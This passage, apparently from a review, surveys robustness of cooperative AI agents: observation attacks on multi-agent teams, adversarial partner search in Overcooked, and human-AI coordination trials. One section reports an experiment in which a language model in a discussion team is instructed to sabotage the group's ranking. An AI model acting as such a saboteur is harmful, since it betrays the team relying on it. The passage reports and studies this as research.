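The second attacker can't even read the observations. It adds a different fixed pattern to each agent's observation, and the patterns are orthogonal. If each observation has four values, three agents could receive $\epsilon(1,1,1,1)$, $\epsilon(1,-1,1,-1)$ and $\epsilon(1,1,-1,-1)$. Any two of these have a dot product of zero, so they shift the agents' observations in unrelated directions, and each changes every value by the maximum allowed.

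Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 tasks. The first needed as few as 1,000 steps of recorded observations, and in two of the six StarCraft battles it was nearly as effective as an attack with full access to the networks. The second was often effective in food-gathering and warehouse games, but in three of the StarCraft battles it hardly beat random noise. An attack could also delay a team that still finished its task, and one food-gathering team's games became almost four times as long.

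These attacks normally disturb every agent at once, so there may be no undisturbed teammate left to respond well. The first attack kept most of its strength only when it disturbed at least half the team. Scores fell fastest in food-gathering tasks where all the agents must act on the same item together, but this needn't mean that their policies were worse, because such tasks magnify small errors. If three agents each independently make the right move 90% of the time, all three make it only 73% of the time.

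### Saboteurs in language-model teams

A hostile member does much less damage when each member could do the whole task alone. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of language models rank 15 objects by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. The models discussed the question for four rounds, then decided the team's answer by majority vote of their final rankings. In one experiment, one member was given the worst possible ranking and told to damage the team's result. The scores barely changed, across several team sizes and mixtures of models.

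Pappu and colleagues suggest that a saboteur's extreme ranking has little effect because the models tend to compromise between their views during discussion. Giving every member about the same weight also keeps the team from making full use of good advice. When one member had the experts' reasoning and the others knew it, the team's error on the yacht task was still 59% higher than that member's error when it worked alone. The gap grew with the size of the team.

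They hypothesize that dilution explains the result, but the vote may explain much of it, since a lone saboteur in a team of four has one vote against three. The experiment also used two small, older models, with three runs per condition. The comparison with StarCraft is useful mainly because this team never needed the saboteur's work. Each of the other models could produce a reasonable ranking, so losing the saboteur's contribution did almost no unavoidable harm, whereas a StarCraft squad that loses a soldier is weaker before anyone reacts. The models had also not trained together for a shared reward, and had no private routines for a saboteur to exploit.

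## Tests and adversarial search with partners who mean to cooperate

Lauffer and colleagues use the term self-sabotage for an adversary in a cooperative game acting against its own interest in scoring points, such as a cook who blocks the serving counter in Overcooked. Neither testing nor training with such an adversary is useful, because nothing the victim does will raise the score. A useful test needs a partner who makes the victim fail but would do well with somebody else. Researchers can write such partners by hand, or search for them automatically if they can keep the search from producing partners that just block the counter.

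### Writing the tests by hand

Knott and colleagues borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where a programmer writes down an awkward input and the correct output. Each of their tests puts an agent in a chosen position with a chosen partner and checks whether the agent does the right thing within a time limit. They had first tried testing robustness with people, but human play varied so much that they would have needed huge samples.

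Some tests have the same right answer whoever the partner is. In others, the answer depends on what the partner is doing, which the agent can sometimes learn only by watching for a while. The table shows an example of each type and the scores of three programs that were not trained by reinforcement learning. Two are versions of a hand-written planner, which lists the jobs to be done, picks one and works out a route. One version has the most capable settings, and the other has settings fitted to recorded human games. The third is a neural network that imitates human players.

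| Type of test | Example | Right response | Best planner | Human-like planner | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | A finished soup is sitting on a counter | Deliver it | 86% | 81% | 21% |
| Partner | The partner insists on delivering the soup it holds | Get out of the way | 95% | 74% | 45% |
| Partner, with memory | The partner has stopped moving | Take over its tasks | 75% | 53% | 29% |

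None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. The best planner had almost no memory, unlike these agents, but beat them even on the memory tests, so the tests weren't unreasonably hard. The agents had trained with models of people instead of copies of themselves, so self-play can't be the only cause of such failures.

Knott and colleagues then started training games from positions that had occurred in human games, which raised the agents' scores on nearly all types of test. But when the agents played with 20 unfamiliar models of people, average reward fell for those that had trained with planners and stayed level for those that had trained with imitators. Average reward alone would therefore have given a developer no reason to make the change.

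Compared with training on imitators alone, training with a mixture of planners and imitators had the opposite effect, raising the average reward but leaving the test scores about the same. The whole gain came from one kitchen. The 20 models used to measure the reward were also an even mixture of planners and imitators, which favoured the agents trained with both.

Hand-written tests cover only the situations their writers think of. Knott and colleagues also discarded situations with no clear right answer. For example, if the partner's hands are empty, the agent could reasonably fetch either a dish or an onion, depending on how the partner likes to play. Conventions matter most in these cases, so an agent might pass every test and still collide with a partner who circles the kitchen in the opposite direction.

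### An adversary who suits somebody else

Lauffer and colleagues automate the search with one restriction. The adversary may lower the victim's score as much as it can, but its policy must be a best response to at least one possible partner:

$$\min_{\pi_a}\ U(\pi_v,\pi_a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_a\in\mathrm{BR}(\pi')\ \text{ for some }\pi'$$

Here $\pi_v$ is the victim's policy, $\pi_a$ is the adversary's, and $\pi'$ is an imaginary partner who may play quite differently from the victim. They illustrate the rule with a small game in which the victim chooses A or B, the adversary chooses C, D or E, and both receive the same payoff:

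| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the victim plays A with probability $p$. On average, C then earns $p$, D earns $1-p$ and E earns −1. An unrestricted adversary always plays E, so the victim scores −1 whatever it does. The restricted adversary cannot play E, because E is never a best response: either C or D always earns at least ½. The lowest average score it can force is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. If the victim always plays A, for example, the adversary plays D and the score is 0. D is a reasonable choice because it is the best response to a partner who plays B. A victim trained against this adversary does best by playing A and B equally often, which guarantees it an average of ½.

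In a two-player zero-sum game, the restriction changes nothing, because the opponent who hurts the victim most is already a best response to it.

Neural networks can't easily be trained under this rule directly, so Lauffer and colleagues use a method called rational policy gradient. It adds another network, the manipulator, which plays with the adversary in a separate copy of the game. Each round of training has four steps:

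1. The program works out how the adversary's weights would change if it took a learning step to raise the score it shares with the manipulator.
2. The adversary with these changed weights plays with the victim.
3. The manipulator adjusts its own play so that the adversary's next learning step will lower the victim's score further.
4. The adversary takes a real learning step with the manipulator.

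In symbols, with $\theta_a$, $\theta_m$ and $\theta_v$ for the weights of the adversary, manipulator and victim, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the sizes of the learning steps:

$$\theta_a'=\theta_a+\alpha\nabla_{\theta_a}U(\theta_m,\theta_a)\qquad\quad \theta_m\leftarrow\theta_m-\beta\nabla_{\theta_m}U(\theta_v,\theta_a')$$

The adversary only tries to score points. In the small game, suppose that the victim always plays A and that the adversary plays C and D equally often. The manipulator sits in the victim's seat and plays B 60% of the time. D then scores slightly more than C for the adversary, and a learning step of size 0.1 raises the adversary's probability of playing D from 0.50 to 0.52. The victim's score falls to 0.48. If the manipulator had played B 70% of the time, that probability would have risen to 0.54 and the victim's score would have fallen to 0.46. So the manipulator learns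 to play B more often, until the adversary always plays D and the victim scores nothing. The manipulator can't teach the adversary to play E, because E loses a point whatever the manipulator does.

The adversary also plays some training games with the victim, though these count for much less. Without these games, the manipulator could lower the score just by leaving the adversary unprepared for the positions the victim reaches.

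The written rule has a loophole when both players can wreck the game. If a partner permanently blocks the serving counter, every policy scores zero with that partner, so every policy is a best response to it, including one that blocks the counter. The training method is less likely to produce such an adversary, because a manipulator that kept the score at zero whatever the adversary did would give the adversary nothing to learn from. But Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that training ends with an adversary that satisfies the rule.

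### The cook who circles the other way

In Cramped Room, the smallest Overcooked kitchen, Lauffer and colleagues attacked a self-play agent that scored 240, or 12 soups a game, when paired with a copy of itself. With the adversary it scored 4.6, less than one soup every four games. The victim's policy relied on the two cooks moving around each other clockwise, but the adversary had learned to go anticlockwise. The cooks ended up face to face, and neither moved out of the way.

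Cramped Room is one of the kitchens where Gessler and colleagues had found almost no gap between self-play and cross-play scores. Ordinary cross-play can therefore miss a nearly total failure that a targeted search finds, just as years of public play did not expose KataGo's weakness. But the adversary here is as inflexible as the victim, and either cook could have solved the problem by stepping aside.

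Lauffer and colleagues made a broader comparison in their coin-collecting game. Two agents pick up red and green coins and then meet. The game draws one coin from each agent's collection, and both agents score a point if the colours match. For this test, the agents couldn't see each other's position.

The researchers tried two attacks that follow the best-response rule. One adversary minimises the victim's score. The other maximises the victim's regret, so it must also score well with a third agent that is learning to work with it. The researchers also trained victims against each adversary. In another method, they trained agents in pairs, rewarding each agent for a high score with its copy and a low score with the other agent, again under the best-response rule.

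| How the victim trained | Score in training | Minimum-score attack | Regret attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| In a diverse pair | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Against a minimum-score adversary | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a regret adversary | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Against a regret adversary, without the rule | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The self-play agent scored 0.96 under the minimum-score attack but only 0.16 under the regret attack. Both adversaries choose from the same set of policies, so the minimum-score adversary could have used the partner that held the agent to 0.16. Its search failed to find a partner that damaging, so the 0.96 is little evidence of the agent's robustness. Agents trained in diverse pairs also did badly under the regret attack, even though their training used rational policy gradient.

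The 0.84 and 0.85 in the fourth row may also be too high. A victim that learns nothing about its partner's colour can't guarantee more than ½, for the same reason as in the small game. Both attacks probably failed to find the worst cooperative partner, unless the agents had some other clue, such as coins disappearing from view.

Agents trained in diverse pairs did better in Overcooked, where agents can see and react to each other. In Forced Coordination, the kitchen with a counter down the middle, they worked almost perfectly with partners from every training method when their job was to collect onions passed across the counter. In the same kitchen, self-play agents trained with a low entropy bonus failed completely with those trained with a high one, although agents from separate high-bonus runs were often compatible with each other. Agents can therefore score well in cross-play within one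 method and still fail with agents from another. Training in diverse pairs took about twice as long as ordinary training, and adding the manipulators roughly tripled that time.

The best-response rule also excludes most partners who make mistakes. A slow beginner or a player who has left the keyboard is not the best partner for anyone who could score more with a faster cook. Knott and colleagues include stationary and random partners in their tests for this reason, and a victim that survives the rational attack may still fail with these partners.

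### Disguising the partner

In 2023 Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh introduced CoMeDi, a method for generating varied training partners. It looks for policies that score well with their own partners and badly with each other, which suggests that they follow different conventions. The bad scores could also come from sabotage, which is less useful for training. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes policies that learn a kind of handshake, a set of opening moves that distinguishes their usual partners from strangers. If the other player doesn't make those moves, the policy ruins the game.

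CoMeDi tries to make it hard for a policy to recognise an unfamiliar partner. According to the *ROTATE* paper by Wang and colleagues, the new policy starts some training games with a partner whose actions come at random from either the new policy's own best response or the earlier policy that works best with the new one. After a while the best response takes over completely, and the new policy earns reward for scoring well from there. A policy that sabotages whenever the position looks unfamiliar would therefore often sabotage its own best response.

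Lauffer and colleagues show that this can't work in every game. In their counterexample, the first player chooses J or K and the second chooses X, Y or Z:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **J** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **K** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The two natural conventions are J with X and K with Z. Each scores 1, and mixed pairs score 0. If the second player in the first pair switches from X to Y, that pair's score falls only to 0.9, but the mixed pair of K and Y scores −1. A program that rewards differences between the pairs therefore selects Y over X. The game lasts one move, so there is no unfamiliar position to disguise. However, Y is worse than X whatever the first player does, so the best-response rule excludes it.

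Lauffer and colleagues also found sabotage in practice. In Cramped Room, CoMeDi's policies scored 220 with their own partners but 2 with each other, because they stood in front of the plate dispenser. Policies trained for diversity under the best-response rule scored 240 in both cases. In a version of the coin game where both players lost points whenever either stood on a certain square, CoMeDi's policies learned to go there when paired with unfamiliar partners.

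Even so, Wang and colleagues found that a new agent trained with CoMeDi's partners worked better with unfamiliar partners than agents from any earlier method they tried. Some sabotage in the training pool evidently doesn't prevent an agent from learning useful conventions from the rest of it.

### Searching among recorded styles of play

Chaudhary and colleagues prevent sabotage by taking away the adversary's control over individual moves. Their method, GOAT, first trains a generative model on 100,000 games played by a varied population of cooperative agents. One part of the model compresses a game into 16 numbers that describe a player's style. The other part uses 16 such numbers and the game so far to select the next move, so any list of 16 numbers defines a partner. They then freeze the model and let the adversary choose only the numbers.

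GOAT's adversary earns the difference between two scores:

$$U(\sigma,\sigma)-U(\pi,\sigma)$$

where $\sigma$ is the generated partner and $\pi$ is the agent in training. This approximates regret by using the partner's score with its own copy in place of its score with a best response. Chaudhary and colleagues also tried an adversary that simply minimised the agent's score. It settled on incompetent partners, such as one that stood still in a corner, and the agent trained with it did much worse. The adversary that maximised the difference moved around the model's range of styles, presumably leaving each region once the agent had learned to handle it.

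The researchers tested GOAT with 40 people recruited online. Each person played six games in random order, each with an agent trained by a different method. In a kitchen where the cooks can make either onion or tomato soup, GOAT scored 38% more than the best earlier method, which picks partners at random from the same kind of generative model. The adversary's choice of partners probably accounts for most of that gain. In Counter Circuit, GOAT's score did not differ significantly from those of the two best earlier methods, perhaps because all three scored close to the maximum.

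The uncertainty about the 38% gain is probably larger than the reported statistics indicate. One p-value is about $10^{-180}$, which is hardly possible with 40 people unless the test counted many observations from each game as independent.

GOAT can miss conventions that the recorded agents never used and that the model can't produce by blending their styles. It may also overlook specialists. A partner that only carries onions and leaves the serving to others could be excellent with the right teammate, but two copies of it would never serve a soup. Its score with its own copy is zero, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. The method of Villin and colleagues is even more limited, since its adversary only chooses how often the agent meets each partner in a given set.

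### Competence in every position

ROTATE lets the adversary control every move of a newly trained partner, and relies on regret and a reward for competence to prevent sabotage. Regret alone does not prevent it. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a partner chooses between X, which gives the team 5 points whatever the agent does, and Y, which gives the team 1 point if the agent picks the better of its two actions and 0 otherwise. If the agent picks the better action with probability $p$, its regret is 0 with X and $1-p$ with Y. A partner that maximises regret will choose Y, although the team can then score at most 1 point.

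The remedy is to add a bonus for how well the partner $\sigma$ could do with its ideal teammate:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\sigma)+\lambda\,\max_{\pi'}U(\pi',\sigma)$$

In the example, X is now worth $5\lambda$ and Y is worth $1-p+\lambda$, so the partner always prefers X once $\lambda$ exceeds ¼.

A partner can score well from the opening position and still cause trouble later. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef that works perfectly in a narrow corridor until someone comes too close. It then stops for the rest of the game, and nobody can finish a dish. It could satisfy the rule from Lauffer and colleagues, because it may be a best response to a teammate who never comes near. ROTATE would penalise it if the agent in training came too close. However, a competent but somewhat slow cook can pass ROTATE's test without being a best response to anyone.

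To apply the test, ROTATE saves positions the partner reaches with the agent in training. It continues the game from those positions with a teammate trained to work well with that partner, and rewards the partner for the score. It also measures the agent's regret from positions the partner reaches with this teammate, which discourages handshakes.

Wang and colleagues tried this in a five-round version of their game with the actions H, T and S, where S costs both players a point and ends the game. Partners that maximised regret from the start of the game chose S with near certainty in more than a third of the possible situations. With a strong competence bonus at the start, partners still sabotaged the game with an average probability of 21%. A strong enough bonus in every position reduced that probability to about zero.

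In the full method, ROTATE repeatedly trains a new partner to expose the agent's current weaknesses, then trains the agent with that partner and all earlier ones. The next table gives average scores with 9 to 13 new partners per kitchen, including other trained agents and hand-written programs. "Minimum-score partners" simply try to lower the score, as an unrestricted adversary does. The last column gives ROTATE's score with its worst partner as a share of the best score the researchers found possible with that partner.

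| Kitchen | ROTATE | CoMeDi | Minimum-score partners | Fictitious co-play | ROTATE's worst partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 175 | 145 | 108 | 129 | 34% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 252 | 168 | 259 | 182 | 56% |
| Coordination Ring | 116 | 112 | 78 | 78 | 42% |
| Forced Coordination | 107 | 104 | 36 | 83 | 47% |
| Counter Circuit | 83 | 72 | 65 | 72 | 39% |

ROTATE did best in four of the five kitchens. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook can make soup alone, so a saboteur can do little harm and training with one mainly teaches independence. The same training did worst in Forced Coordination, where nobody can score alone. With models that imitate human players, ROTATE earned 61% to 87% of what those models score with copies of themselves, while each of the other methods fell below 60% in at least one kitchen.

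Even so, in every kitchen the agent lost at least nearly half of the available score with its worst partner. Incompatible conventions may make some of that loss unavoidable.

The best size for the competence bonus also varied by task. In three of Wang and colleagues' six tasks, a medium bonus gave better results with new partners than a large one, because partners who accommodate the agent too readily expose few of its weaknesses. In the other three, the large bonus was better. The bonus also discourages partners who stop moving or act at random, although real players sometimes do both. ROTATE can underestimate regret if the teammate it trains for a partner is poor. For one partner in Counter Circuit, that teammate scored 113, but a teammate trained separately for twice as long scored 137.

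### Partners made from the agent's own play

*Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require training partners. It creates each partner by mixing the agent's own policy with random behaviour that favours certain actions. For example, a partner might follow the agent's policy most of the time and otherwise tend to move left. The method generates many such partners and picks those near the limit of what the agent can currently handle, judged by how much the results vary.

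If a pair completes a task with probability $p$ and otherwise fails, the variance of the result is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=\tfrac12$ and zero when the pair always succeeds or always fails. Selecting partners by this variance therefore excludes complete saboteurs without a special rule, along with partners the agent has already mastered. Ruhdorfer and colleagues report that, in a trial with people, agents trained this way scored higher than agents from all the other methods they compared. The players also found them more adaptive, more human-like and less frustrating.

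Random behaviour produces the hesitant and clumsy partners that the best-response rule excludes. But a partner built from the agent's own policy tends to share the agent's conventions, so the method may never generate a competent cook who consistently goes round the other way. If it did, and the agent failed with that cook every time, the program would skip the cook, as it would a saboteur, because the results wouldn't vary.

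## Trials with human partners

People make more mistakes than trained agents, have habits of their own and vary widely in skill. They also learn while they play. Someone who keeps bumping into an agent in a corridor may notice that it only goes clockwise and start going clockwise too. That raises the score and makes the agent look like a better partner than it is. Most simulated partners have frozen policies and can't adapt in this way, so simulations may be a poor guide to how an agent will do with people.

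### Imitating people from recorded games

In 2019 Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained without human data with an agent trained to work with a model of a person. They first recruited pairs of people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and recorded them playing Overcooked. They discarded games that ended early or scored below roughly what one person could score alone, which left 12 to 17 games for each of the five kitchens.

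They divided these games at random into two sets and trained an imitation model on each. Each model received 64 numbers describing the position, such as the distance to the nearest onion, and learned to predict the person's next move. One model served as a training partner, and the other, the human proxy, stood in for a person in tests. Because the proxy was trained on different games, an agent trained with the first model was tested with a partner it had not trained with.

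The models were crude and sometimes got stuck after walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a model move at random after three steps in the same place. In Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, most models scored about as well with copies of themselves as the average person did with another person. They did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

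Carroll and colleagues then trained three kinds of agent for each kitchen. One learned by self-play, another by population-based training with a population of three, and the third, the human-aware agent, by playing with the imitation model. In most kitchens, an agent that trained with a competent model from the start relied on the model and never learned to play well. The researchers therefore started the human-aware agent in self-play and gradually replaced its copy of itself with the imitation model, except in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can score alone.

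The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with themselves. When paired with the human proxy, they struggled even to match the imitation model's score with the same proxy, and the human-aware agent did much better. Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent directly with the proxy to estimate the best score anyone could reach with it. That agent scored lower with the proxy than a self-play pair did, because the proxy is slow and makes mistakes, so part of the self-play agents' drop was unavoidable. The self-play agents also scored far below the agent trained with the proxy, and that part of the drop was regret.

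The researchers tested a planner in two kitchens that recalculates a nearly optimal plan for both cooks after every move. It too did badly with the proxy, often because its plans relied on the partner never wasting a step. A planner with an exact model of the proxy did well, but when the researchers gave it the other imitation model instead, it often got stuck in a loop with the proxy for the rest of the game. Relying too heavily on a model of human play can therefore hurt an agent's performance.

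### Sixty players in five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues next tested the three kinds of agent with 60 people from Mechanical Turk, aged 20 to 59. Each person played one 400-step game in every kitchen, always with the same kind of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. In some cases, people scored significantly more with it than pairs of people did together.

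The type of agent had a significant effect in an analysis of variance (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). The F statistic compares the differences between the groups' averages with the variation within groups, and would be close to 1 if the agents were equally good partners. In follow-up tests, the human-aware agent did better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). Carroll and colleagues think the human-aware agent did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit because the imitation models were so poor there that the agent learned to expect the wrong things from its partner.

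The evidence is weaker than these p-values suggest. The study had only 60 people, so a test with 224 degrees of freedom must have treated each game as a separate data point, although five games by the same person aren't independent. The researchers had also removed 41 games. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early, but in many, the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. Carroll and colleagues suspected that these players, who knew their partner was an AI, wanted to find out where it would fail.

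With the removed games included, the overall effect was F(2,250) = 4.10, and the human-aware agent's advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = .06). The paper reports p < .01 for the overall effect here as well, but that F value corresponds to a p of about .018. The human-aware agent was probably the better partner, though the margin is less certain than the simulations suggested.

The gap between the agents was also smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues guess that people worked out how to get the other agents to perform well, which the proxy couldn't do. The comparison isn't exact, because the team improved the training settings after the trial and reran only the simulations.

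### The agent that waits at one pot

In Asymmetric Advantages, which has two pots, people had to adapt to a self-play agent that used only the top one. The agent would stand waiting for the person to deliver a soup from that pot while the person was busy filling the bottom one. The human-aware agent used both pots, as people do.

In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually acted as if traffic would go one way for each part of the job. When a person came from the other direction, the two collided repeatedly until the person gave way. The human-aware agent could lead or follow. It kept to the shorter route when taking a plate to a finished soup, even with a person in the way, but tended to go whichever way the person was going when it carried onions.

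People can compensate for some of these faults. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried a soup right and then down, although down, right and down again would have avoided a person standing in the top right corner. People learned to stay out of that corner. A team's score therefore depends on how adaptable both players are, and a rigid agent may score well because its partner does all the adapting. The human-aware agent gained less from people's adaptability because it had fewer fixed habits for them to learn. It also couldn't learn to use that adaptability, since the imitation model it trained with never adapted.

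### Human data or wider experience?

Carroll and colleagues believed that the human-aware agent did better because it had learned what people do. But they acknowledged that training with any erratic partner might have helped just as much. The imitation model acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent that trains with it encounters a wider range of positions.

They gave two reasons to doubt this. First, population-based training should also widen an agent's experience, yet it didn't help. Second, a planner can calculate a move from any position, even an unfamiliar one, but theirs still did badly when its model of its partner was wrong. The first reason is weaker, because a population of three agents that all learn together may provide very little variety. Strouse and colleagues later found that a population of 32 agents trained together did significantly better than self-play.

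Fictitious co-play was a better test because it uses no human data. Strouse and colleagues trained agents with different pools of frozen partners to find out which kind of variety mattered. Some pools left out the usual untrained and half-trained partners. The table shows the average number of soups per 540-step game across the five kitchens.

| Partners in training | With a human proxy | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
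|---|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| All three stages, several network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Fully trained only, several network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Each pool contained 32 separately trained partners, so the agent in the second row had met many conventions. It still delivered less than half as many soups with the human proxy as the agent that had also trained with beginners. Playing well with a human-like partner therefore seems to depend in large part on tolerating slow or clumsy play, which supports the explanation based on wider experience. Training with more partners also helped, but the gain was small beyond 32. The agent delivered 8.4 soups with the proxy after training with four partners, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128.

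Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each played 20 one-minute games with agents from five training methods, in random order, and after every second game said which of the last two partners they preferred. They earned $4 plus 10 cents per soup. The average bonus was $6.74, or about 3.4 soups per game.

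Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent. The difference was largest against self-play (t = 12.3), and smaller against the population of 32 (t = 8.2) and an agent trained with an imitation model of people (t = 7.8). As in the earlier trial, the agent trained with the imitation model beat self-play. The fictitious co-play agent did worse with people, too, when its training left out the untrained and half-trained partners.

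In kitchens with two pots, it also used both almost equally. It used its preferred pot about 55% of the time and people used theirs about 57% of the time, while all the other agents strongly favoured one pot. One participant noticed that some partners moved around them, while others got stuck until the participant moved.

People preferred the fictitious co-play agent too, but less decisively. Their preference for it over the agent trained with the imitation model was barely significant (p = .047). They also preferred the imitation-model agent to the one trained in the population of 32 (p = .003), although those two delivered about the same number of soups.

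The trial shows that an agent can learn to work with people without human data, but such data may still be useful. The imitation models were trained on only five recorded games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues had, and each model used half of the data. Better models might have produced a stronger rival agent. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining varied partners with human-like ones.

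### One partner in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had also proposed separating the two explanations by training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens. They thought that enough variety might force self-play agents to learn general ways of coordinating instead of routines for one kitchen. Jha and colleagues did this in 2025 with a method they call cross-environment cooperation. The agent trains only with a copy of itself, but the kitchen changes from game to game.

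The first test used a small game in which two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid and earn a reward when they stand on different green squares. In the fixed version, self-play agents might learn "red goes up and blue goes down", which fails with a partner who has learned the reverse. In the varied version, the starting points and green squares move every game, so such a rule is no use.

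Jha and colleagues tested agents trained on the varied version in the fixed game, which the agents had never seen, with partners from separate training runs. The agents scored 0.931, where one that always adapts perfectly would score about 0.955, and beat fictitious co-play agents that had trained on the fixed game. The advantage remained when agents could see only the squares around them. Varied training then averaged 0.74, compared with 0.61 for fictitious co-play and 0.03 for self-play. But varied environments didn't remove the problem of choosing between conventions. When the researchers doubled the number of solutions by adding a second pair of squares that also earned the reward, agents with varied training scored only 0.404, compared with 0.251 for fictitious co-play and 0.083 for self-play.

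For Overcooked, they wrote a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, sometimes rotates them, and places the pots, onions, plates and serving counters at random. The program never produced the five standard kitchens, so they could serve as a test, though agents trained on its kitchens had already seen their walls. In 100 other new kitchens, fictitious co-play agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero with separately trained partners.

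The human trial used two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, with 40 people from Prolific in each. Everyone played 200-step games with several agents in random order and answered questions after each game. Unlike the other main agents, the cross-environment agent had not trained in the kitchen where the trial took place, but it still scored significantly more with people than fictitious co-play did (p < .001).

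The cross-environment agent scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes one partner act partly at random and trains the agent to predict its partner's actions. Yet people rated the cross-environment agents above all the others. They rated a version with some extra practice in the test kitchen significantly higher than E3T (p < .01). People found the cross-environment agent the most adaptable and the least frustrating, and it collided with them least often.

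Jha and colleagues suggest that the same trait may explain both results. An agent that follows its partner's lead will also follow a bad plan, and one that steps aside loses time. If so, the agent with the higher score isn't clearly the better partner, especially if a person would rather be slow than be pushed around.

The trial supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had considered unlikely. An agent can become a better partner for people by training in more environments, without human data or varied partners. But E3T's higher score suggests that training with an unpredictable partner also helps. When Jha and colleagues combined the two methods by training E3T agents in varied kitchens, the agents averaged 28 with separately trained partners in the five standard kitchens, compared with 131 for cross-environment training alone. They thought the combination was too noisy for a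 network of that size and would need longer training.

### Varying the kitchens and the partners

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, made the combination work by training in two stages, as fictitious co-play does. They first trained separate self-play agents across the generated kitchens and saved each at an early, middle and late stage. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent with them, again across many kitchens. If $U_m(\pi,\sigma)$ is the score of agent $\pi$ with partner $\sigma$ in kitchen $m$, the three methods maximise different averages:

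$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\,U_{m_0}(\pi,\sigma)}_{\text{fictitious co-play}}\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{m}\,U_m(\pi,\pi)}_{\text{cross-environment}}\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{m,\sigma}\,U_m(\pi,\sigma)}_{\text{both}}$$

Fictitious co-play varies the partner in one kitchen $m_0$, and cross-environment training varies the kitchen but keeps the agent's own copy as its partner.

The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game. To do this correctly, it has to anticipate both changes in the kitchen, such as when a soup will finish cooking, and its partner's actions.

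Their first test was a foraging game in which two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Cross-environment agents did well when the goals moved, but when they also had a new partner, they scored about half as much as the new method. The self-play agents had evidently developed conventions despite their varied training. Zhang and colleagues found the same in Overcooked. In one position in the Counter Circuit layout, an agent holding an onion stands below a pot. Some self-play agents preferred to keep walking left, while others preferred to go up to the pot.

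They then recruited 73 people through Prolific, aged 19 to 72, and randomly assigned each to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each person played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order, and rated them on a five-point scale. Participants were paid $11 for about half an hour. The agent trained with both kinds of variety scored significantly higher on average than all five others, including the cross-environment agent and fictitious co-play. People also rated it the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. Unlike four of the other five agents, it had not trained in the kitchen where it was tested.

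The agent seems to estimate how skilled its partner is. Zhang and colleagues could tell from its internal activity, better than chance, whether a simulated partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and the estimate improved as the game went on. With people, the same readout loosely tracked how much Overcooked experience they reported. The agent also acts differently depending on its partner's skill. In one position in Coordination Ring, one pot holds two onions and the nearer pot holds one. With a skilled partner, the agent drops its onion into the nearer pot, since the partner will probably add the last one. With a beginner, it tends to walk to the other pot and complete that soup itself.

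It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from variety. In simulation, the agent did clearly worse without the prediction task, and the human trial didn't test a version without it. The trial also left out E3T, which had outscored the cross-environment agent when paired with people the year before. The new method needs far more training, since six partners and the final agent each train for 3 billion steps.

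More variety among the partners isn't always better either. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in a pool differ in their choice of action in the same position. CoMeDi, which rewards partners for playing badly with each other, had the most varied pool, with an average of 0.429. The new method's pool averaged 0.299, slightly less than the 0.309 for fictitious co-play. So the winning agent's training partners were not unusually varied, at least by this measure, but it trained with them in many more kitchens.

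### Good scores with a disliked partner

In the card game Hanabi, people's opinion of an agent can differ much more from the team's score. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, by Siu, Peña and colleagues, reports a 2021 trial with 29 people, most of whom considered themselves experienced players. Each played three games with an other-play agent, trained to avoid arbitrary codes, and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. The players didn't know which agent was which.

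The researchers expected the other-play agent to score higher and be more popular. Scores did not differ significantly (p = .71), and participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better and thought it was the better Hanabi player. They were divided only on mental workload, and some said the other-play agent was less work because they had given up trying to cooperate with it. One participant complained that the agent threw away the cards it had received hints about.

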